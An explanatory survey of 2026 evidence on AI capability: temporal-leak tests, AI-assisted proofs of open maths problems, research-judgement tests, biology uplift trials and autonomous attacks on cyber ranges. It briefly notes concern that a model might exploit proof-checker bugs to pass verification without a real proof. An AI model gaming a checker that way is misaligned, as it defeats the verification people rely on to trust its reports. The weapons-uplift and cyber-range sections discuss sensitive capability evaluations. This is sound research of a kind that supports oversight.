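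Stricter prompts don't reliably stop a model from using later knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) instructs a model to assume it never learned a later fact, even if the fact feels obvious. But Yakura and colleagues note that such instructions are especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model might avoid the words "general relativity" but still try curved space first because it knows that this works. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reduces these leaks with a different kind of prompt but can't guarantee that the model has forgotten anything.

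Disguising a historical discovery only partly prevents a model from recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a model with 20 billion parameters which of two candidates reinterpreted existing evidence, as Einstein did with Lorentz's equations. The study used three historical episodes and two invented ones, with 12 trials each. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with the names replaced, about the same as guessing. On relativity it was right every time in both conditions, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable even when the variables are renamed. On the invented episodes, replacing the names lowered its accuracy from 83% to 25%, so the names must have helped in some way other than by reminding it of history.

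### Recent results and invented worlds

Strong models can take a version of the test that uses discoveries made after their training. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Vague answers score nothing, but neither does a different material that would work equally well. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. These tasks test whether a model can find new cases within a known science, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than developing a new theory of gravity.

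Their theory also shows why an examiner should expect many wrong answers. If a share γ of a model's plausible new guesses is true, it makes

γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every false guess. At γ = 0.1, that is one discovery for every nine mistakes. A rule that ends the test at the first wrong answer would fail such a model nine times out of ten, even though a laboratory that could check all ten guesses might be delighted with it.

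*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events a few months after its stated cutoff, and recommends using the model's release date as a safer limit. Examiners also have to turn off web search. In *InquiTree* (2026), a test built from scientific papers, all the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cutoff. A likely reason is that they remembered the older papers, although the newer papers may also have been harder.

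Invented worlds avoid the problem of dates because no book contains their laws. Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can find a simple theory of such a world. In a related experiment, 张 reports, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, and it came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each. That model was specialised, so the result doesn't show how a leading language model would do. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) does test leading models in altered worlds, and publishes its prompts, all the answers and the judges' verdicts, so outsiders can check for hints and generous grading.

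### What a small model's failure shows

GPT-1900 scored no better than guessing on the harder school science questions. This may be partly because the questions are in modern English, since rewriting a different test in older prose raised the model's score from 32.3% to 36.0%. But a model this weak at school science had almost no chance of discovering relativity, so its failure is very weak evidence about whether language models in general could.

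Talkie's makers have also trained a model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computation, and it could serve as a control. Examiners could ask the modern model to explain general relativity and derive its main predictions. If it can't do so even after training on text about the theory, the historical model's failure shows only that both models are too weak. If the modern model succeeds and the historical one fails, that would be some evidence that models of that size can't make the discovery themselves.

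Even that result would be weak evidence about what much larger models can do. On the Remote Labor Index, newer models soon completed many of the projects that earlier ones had failed. A small model's success would be much more informative than its failure, because larger models can usually do what smaller ones can.

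## Check the record of discoveries

We can learn little from the failures of small historical models, but the leading models of 2026 have a record of real discoveries. The objection to exam scores was that a high scorer may still be unable to discover anything new. Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the best fields for testing this, because models have attempted thousands of open problems there.

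### From FrontierMath to open problems

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, models solved under 2% of its problems. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. Todd had predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters. Models reached 94% by September of that year.

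The FrontierMath problems already had answers. In the same year, models began to solve problems that had none:

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who produced it | Who or what checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May | Disproof of a conjecture about distances between points | OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow | OpenAI model | Lean |
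| 5 October | Refutation of the 3SUM and shortest paths hypotheses | Anthropic model | Two computer scientists |
| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems | OpenAI model | Lean, for 42% of them |
| 26 October | Local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures | OpenAI model | Lean |
| 26–27 October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Lean |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge and Claude | Lean |
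| 24 November | Two central problems in optimization | OpenAI model | Lean, for one of them |

The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, is that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at its peak. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. People had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025, as 杨 (2026) recounts in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. OpenAI's model proved both in every dimension using a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

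In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, describes the problems settled in November as the field's two big open problems. Linear programming means finding the best plan under constraints such as budgets and capacities. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and the best one is at a corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners, and the model disproved it. The widely used simplex method moves along edges, so it can need a very large number of steps even if it takes the shortest path. The other result is an efficient linear programming algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

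These results refute the objection in its general form. How much the models did by themselves is a separate question, and the answer varies by case.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers widely believed that no method could lower either exponent, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The post includes a draft from two years earlier whose author shared that belief. Each problem is linked to some 15 to 20 others that could be solved faster if, and only if, it could.

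Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The saving is tiny. For a billion numbers,

n^0.0008 ≈ 1.017,

so the new method would save less than 2% of the steps even if it had no extra overhead. It would halve the work only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, which could not exist. The result matters because many other hardness results rested on the old belief.

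Anthropic gave Alman and Vassilevska Williams a finished proof from an internal model, so their account leaves open how much guidance the model had before that. They did not choose the problem or steer the model themselves. They checked and rewrote the proof, citing the original work where the model had reinvented known results. They also removed the method's reliance on random choices, extended it to a possibly harder problem and made the proof readable for people outside the specialty.

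The main idea was not entirely new. Vassilevska Williams had suspected since 2019 that a related set of conjectures was false, and had told her students how she would refute them. One student, Shyan Akmal, tried her approach with several of the algebraic identities behind fast matrix multiplication. None worked, and he left his notes untouched from March 2023. The model's proof uses the same approach with an identity from a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith.

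Vassilevska Williams then tested two publicly available Claude models by giving them Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper with the conjectures. Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. After a second prompt, each reached a result that leads by known steps to faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. Without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts, and Fable once replied that it didn't think a refutation existed along that route.

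She ran each model only once with the notes, but the contrast is still informative. Given the right approach, a public model did the remaining work in about an hour. The internal model found the approach and paired it with the right identity, apparently without having seen the notes. Vassilevska Williams thinks that people would have succeeded too if they had kept trying. She also thinks that the model could succeed only because of the field's earlier work, though the same is true of most human proofs.

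### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer at a predictable average rate. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the true number of primes can stray from the prediction. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function is zero has real part ½. The number of primes below x then differs from the prediction by at most roughly √x.

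OpenAI's release of 6 October included the partial result that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that this limits the difference to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, the limit is about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full hypothesis. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November.

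Alpöge chose both the problem, which he had planned to work on since he was a student, and the approach. A simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers, has a known proof that depends on functions with repeated zeros. Finding a repeated zero involves differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude combined two ideas that got around this in a toy problem, and Alpöge then picked out the real situation that resembled it.

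From there Claude did much of the work. It suggested, for example, that a sum of length X needed a chain of about √X theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift does part of what a repeated zero does. Alpöge writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used. He could hardly have finished the proof alone, at least not in a few weeks.

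It is harder to say whether Claude needed Alpöge's guidance. In August, Anthropic's staff had asked a research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reports that it found a new result about the zeta function along the way and volunteered to write it up. Alpöge's guidance may explain the better result in November, or the model may have improved. An experiment like Vassilevska Williams's, comparing Claude's work with and without Alpöge's hints, would help settle the question.

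A written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released it only in Lean, in 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

1. Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
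3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth ground matters because proof checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one rather than prove the theorem. Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

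Mathematicians know that the proof is right, but they do not yet understand it. Rubinstein still takes thirteen steps on trust in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide written with three AI systems. Understanding may come sooner than the proof's original length suggests, because on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

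A Lean check also covers only the Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem in Lean holds, but the written argument needs to be checked separately.

### Why mathematics suits models

A developer can have a computer check a million attempted proofs in training, and a mathematician can let a model fail repeatedly at no risk. OpenAI's October release shows how much these advantages help. The company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, or about 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

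A success rate of one in eleven would be dangerous in surgery or engineering, but in mathematics the failures only use up computing time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 in total. A laboratory that needed a month of experiments to test each idea could not afford ten failures for every success.

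Even in mathematics, the advantage is smaller when nobody has formalized the proof. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others.

Models may also do well where people have stopped looking. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved the central conjecture about the answer. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks mathematicians had made little progress because they believed the conjecture, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

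The Exponential Time Hypothesis is another example. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with n. Hundreds of papers assumed this. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method faster than the hypothesis allows. It appeared one day after OpenAI announced its own refutation.

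In these cases, models contradicted what nearly every expert believed, so Wolf's prediction that they would be yes-men was wrong, at least for questions with checkable answers. But counterexamples make up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, so human prejudice can't explain most of the models' success.

Few of these theorems are useful yet. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas could do useful things with some of them. The discoveries have not yet brought the power that some people expect from them.

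### Better at answering than at choosing

Every problem in the table came from people, and most had been famous for decades. Two other results suggest that models are weaker at less well-defined tasks.

The first concerns elliptic curves, equations such as y² = x³ − 2. A curve's rank measures how rich its set of fractional solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches broke the record for the highest known rank three times, raising it from at least 29 to at least 32. But *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They did not settle whether ranks have a limit, which remains an open question.

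The second is a test of research judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the best model may have done barely better than guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

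The labels are opinions, and people match them only about three quarters of the time. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them, which is the problem Manheim raises about answer keys. But better judgement would be unlikely to produce scores so close to chance. The study also covers only one young field, and choosing between mathematical conjectures may be easier.

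### Physics, chemistry and biology

Shalyt and colleagues argued in July 2026 that AI has gone through the history of physics backwards. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating patterns without knowing any laws. Kepler then found equations that fitted the planets' motions, and Newton and Einstein found principles from which such equations follow. Early AI programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched for equations in data, as Kepler did. The most successful recent systems, such as GraphCast, which forecasts the weather from past weather, are more like the ancient astronomers because they make predictions without any explicit law.

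Developers have a good reason to favor prediction, since large networks trained on plenty of data often predict better, faster and with less computation than explicit equations. Shalyt and colleagues object that new fundamental theories tend to start where data are scarce or where people have misunderstood them. A system that only predicts also has no stated assumptions for a physicist to question. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and their table has a question mark in place of AI examples for the last category. They think AI lacks the skill of posing the right question and finding principles to guide the search for an answer.

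The historical trend is weak evidence about what AI can do. Shalyt and colleagues themselves attribute it to incentives and practical choices, so it mainly shows what people have wanted to build. We can also infer little from it about language models, which write out their reasoning in symbols and have already found formulas for particle scattering. Anyone can inspect each step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it is not a black box, even if nobody can yet take in the whole.

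The claim about posing questions has held up better. None of the autumn's results is a new framework for physics. OpenAI's October release included a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a rigorous mathematical object, but physicists had already been testing that theory in particle accelerators for decades. Unlike the other two results OpenAI announced that day, the proof isn't written in Lean, and experts including a Nobel laureate are reviewing it.

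Results that experiments have confirmed are more modest, and people did a larger share of the work. Shalyt and colleagues call protein folding by AlphaFold the most prominent success of AI for science so far. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and laboratory measurements have repeatedly confirmed its accuracy. People chose the problem, designed the network, and spent decades measuring the protein shapes used to train it. AlphaFold is also a specialized system that cannot answer biology exam questions, so its success is not evidence that high exam scores lead to discoveries.

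A result from February 2026 is more relevant because it involved a general language model. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design recipes for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. After more than 36,000 recipes, the cost of making the protein was about 40% below the previous best. People had chosen the goal, built the laboratory and prepared the reagents. The improvement is useful, but it concerns a known process and a single protein, and the model needed tens of thousands of measurements to find it.

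This fits what Einstein's case suggested about biology, where the missing facts are specific and someone has to collect them. Automated laboratories will make that cheaper, but cells will still grow much more slowly than Lean checks a proof.

### Whether the scores foretold the discoveries

People who took rising FrontierMath scores as a sign that models would soon prove new theorems were right, and those who dismissed the scores as exam technique made the worse prediction. But the evidence for a general link between test scores and real-world capability is weaker than it looks, because nearly every measure of AI rose over the same period.

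The scores were a poor guide to when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that it was no closer to a solution than before. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The magazine and the forecasters could see that models had nearly full marks on FrontierMath, but a test with only 6 points left to gain can't distinguish a model that is about to prove the hypothesis from one that is ten years away.

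People also couldn't have predicted from the test scores how many open problems AI would solve. OpenAI's model succeeded on about 9% of the 4,000 problems, while the company had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The rate evidently depends on which problems people choose and what they count as a success.

A test that resembled research more closely was a better early sign of a discovery. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten problems from their own work under the name First Proof. They had solved the problems but not published the solutions, and a model had to write complete proofs. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. OpenAI thought at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct. Three months later, another of its models disproved Erdős's conjecture about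 distances.

High scores on mathematics tests have so far predicted mathematical discoveries, but not research judgement. Models newer than those that scored nearly full marks on FrontierMath chose between proposals about as well as chance. High scores on chemistry or biology exams have not been followed by a comparable run of discoveries.

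## Judge a claim about weapons

Most of the weapons that governments worry about already exist, so a model could help someone make one without discovering anything. It might only need to explain a known procedure that the person couldn't otherwise carry out. The shortage of AI discoveries in biology is therefore little reason to think that models can't help people make biological weapons.

People who say that AI can help make weapons may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

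| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The model knows what specialists know | Scores on written tests that specialists in the same subject also took |
| It helps novices | A trial in which chance decides which beginners get the model, and all of them attempt the practical work |
| It helps experts | The same kind of trial with trained people |
| It can devise something new | A design or method that nobody had before and that works when someone tries it |

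Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

### What the models know

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. According to METR's Luca Righetti, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. The model got 43.8% of the questions right, while the experts averaged about 22% when they could search the internet but couldn't ask colleagues or an AI.

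The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question has five statements, and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly would score 0.74⁵ ≈ 22%, and someone who judges 85% correctly would score 0.85⁵ ≈ 44%. A model could therefore double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage on each statement.

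The test is good evidence that o3 had a specialist's knowledge of virology. But in each question, someone has already done part of the task by noticing the problem, describing it in technical terms and listing possible answers. A beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest test of whether this knowledge helps beginners is a trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

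The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of each goal, but no instructions for reaching it, and they had to choose their supplies from a list that included useless ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The tasks stood in for the work of building a virus but used only low-risk materials. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

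The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without. The difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
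| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimate that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, they estimate 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

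These intervals are consistent with anything from a slight decrease in the chance of success to more than a doubling of it, but not with the idea that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into virologists.

Few people completed all three core tasks, but more did than we would expect if success at each task were independent. In that case, the share would have been about 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 2% of the people with models and about 1% of the people without. The actual shares were higher partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, and probably also because the same able people did well at several tasks. The few who finished matter more for security than the average participant, but we can't learn much about them from nine successes.

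Both the models and the people who used them contributed to the poor results. In the cloning task, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. But as in the medical advice trial, some people evidently didn't get all the help they could from the models. Of the people with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in one. By the eighth week, people with models found them less helpful than they had in the second, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

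*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with a result more favourable to AI. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

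One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four with the model and two without it. (The paper gives the second total as three, which contradicts its own account.) Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so we can't tell how many would have succeeded without that help. While designing the trial, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, but it kept telling people to press a red button that didn't exist.

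### Novices at a computer

Beginners gain much more from models when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

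Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The results for three of those tests were:

| Test | Novices with models | Experts with the internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% |

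On the first of these tests, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%.

Novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, so a novice who copied its answers would have scored nearly twice the group's average. But the novices had several models to choose from and couldn't know which one to trust.

Models gave participants no advantage on one long task, for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants had little need for a model because they didn't have to find the information themselves. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

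Both this trial and Active Site's used models from 2025, so better models don't explain why the results are so different. The participants and scoring differed too, but the most likely explanation is the kind of task. A model can supply the answer to a question, and the novice only has to enter it, but a novice in a laboratory has to turn the model's advice into skilled work, such as keeping a dish of cells alive.

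### How far the laboratory results are reassuring

The laboratory results surprised experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of the Active Site trial. The median predictions for completing the core tasks were 12% for participants using the internet alone and 27% for those who also used models. The virologists predicted 30% and 40%, and were less accurate than either of the other groups.

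The researchers also asked how likely people were, by accident or on purpose, to cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without.

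A small reduction seems about right, since the trial would probably have missed a moderate effect. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. There were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is evidence against the large effect that many experts expected, but not against a smaller one that could still matter.

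The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt to make a weapon, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and stronger motivation, and could ask other people for help, which the trial prohibited.

The trial's most serious limitation is its age. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and developers have released several generations since, so we can't use it to show that the models of December 2026 give beginners little help. Forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find that 7% of people with models succeed, and one in 2030 to find 11%. These numbers are a weak guide, because the forecasters had just overestimated AI's help in the laboratory, while forecasters in general have more often underestimated AI.

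Righetti, who helped run the trial, recommends running a new one about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he estimates for a well-known biology benchmark. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such trials.

### Experts and new designs

Trained people may gain more from a model than beginners do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. In early 2024, OpenAI gave written tasks about biological threats to 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the overall effect mild at most and not statistically significant. It also reports that in a RAND exercise, access to a model did not significantly change the viability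 of people's attack plans.

Later models seem to help experts more. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the marks for written plans when they had AI and 37% when they had only the internet. The assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial in which experts do the laboratory work.

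Some critics of the Active Site trial think it tested the wrong people, because experts will learn to use a new capability before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, the model may have been helping experts for a long time. The argument for testing novices is that there are far more of them.

Some invented numbers show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose that one person in a million wants to carry out a mass attack. A country with 200 million adults then has 200 such people, while its 100,000 trained biologists include only 0.1 on average. If a novice has a one-in-a-million chance of success and an expert has a 5% chance, doubling both adds

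200 × 0.000001 = 0.0002

expected successes from novices and

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

from experts, 25 times as many. But if a novice's chance starts at one in 10,000, doubling it adds 0.02, and novices become the bigger concern. So the answer depends mainly on how close novices already are to succeeding, and the low completion rates in the Active Site trial suggest that most are not close.

Willingness to attack may not be evenly spread either. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks in the United States to a government biodefence researcher. Aum's biological attacks failed, though, despite the group's training and money.

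Trials with experts are harder to run because, as Righetti points out, experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is original research. Experts also differ greatly in experience, which makes it hard to form two comparable groups. Researchers could avoid this problem by having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it.

It is even harder to test whether a model could devise a new biological weapon, because nobody can responsibly make one to see if it works, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes. According to the review, AI agents have outperformed the median expert on several computer-based design tasks. That is some evidence of design skill, but a biological design is unproven until someone tests it in a laboratory.

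### What written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would let someone else ride one on the first try. If making a weapon depends on such skill, a model trained on everything ever published may still be unable to give a novice all the knowledge they need.

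The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). If written information were enough, every country after the first should have found the bomb much easier to build. The Soviet Union had reports from spies inside the American project, and some of Britain's scientists had worked on it. Yet the first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, and Britain took more than five years to build a bomb after deciding to do so.

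MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that computer programs could not replace judgement. New designers learned this judgement over years of work with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would die out and people would have to reinvent it.

But the delays could also be explained by each country's need to produce the nuclear material, which is slow and expensive however well its designers understand the bomb. The first American, Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all worked, so each country acquired or reinvented whatever skill it lacked.

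The Nth Country Experiment is more direct evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi. From 1964 to 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore had a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience try to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it to the laboratory's specialists, who told them how it would have turned out. After about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

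The physicists evidently managed without the designers' tacit knowledge. But they didn't have to build anything, so the experiment didn't test the skills of the machinists, chemists and engineers that a real project needs. The biology trials show the same contrast, with large gains on paper and small ones in the laboratory.

The physicists also had unusually good advisers. A model that could reliably predict the results of people's experiments would be much more useful for making weapons than one that could only summarize the literature. In biology, models were still far from this in early 2026, as GPT-5 showed when it relied on thousands of measurements for one protein.

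Tacit knowledge isn't a fixed barrier either. Biologists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, but 55% of the beginners in the Active Site trial mastered it in eight weeks without a mentor or a model. Models may also be able to put some tacit knowledge into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), novices learned from a model's account of what experts know but don't usually say. With one of the three methods tested, these novices came closer to the experts' performance than novices who learned from the experts' own explanations. But the task was writing conversational replies, and manual skill is probably harder to teach in writing.

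### Cyber weapons

Attacks on computers are much easier to test, because researchers can let a model carry out the whole attack in a simulated network, called a cyber range, without harming anyone. In April 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

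AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Earlier ranges had a weak route for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody deliberately put one in this range. Two OpenAI models got in anyway, without human help:

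| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

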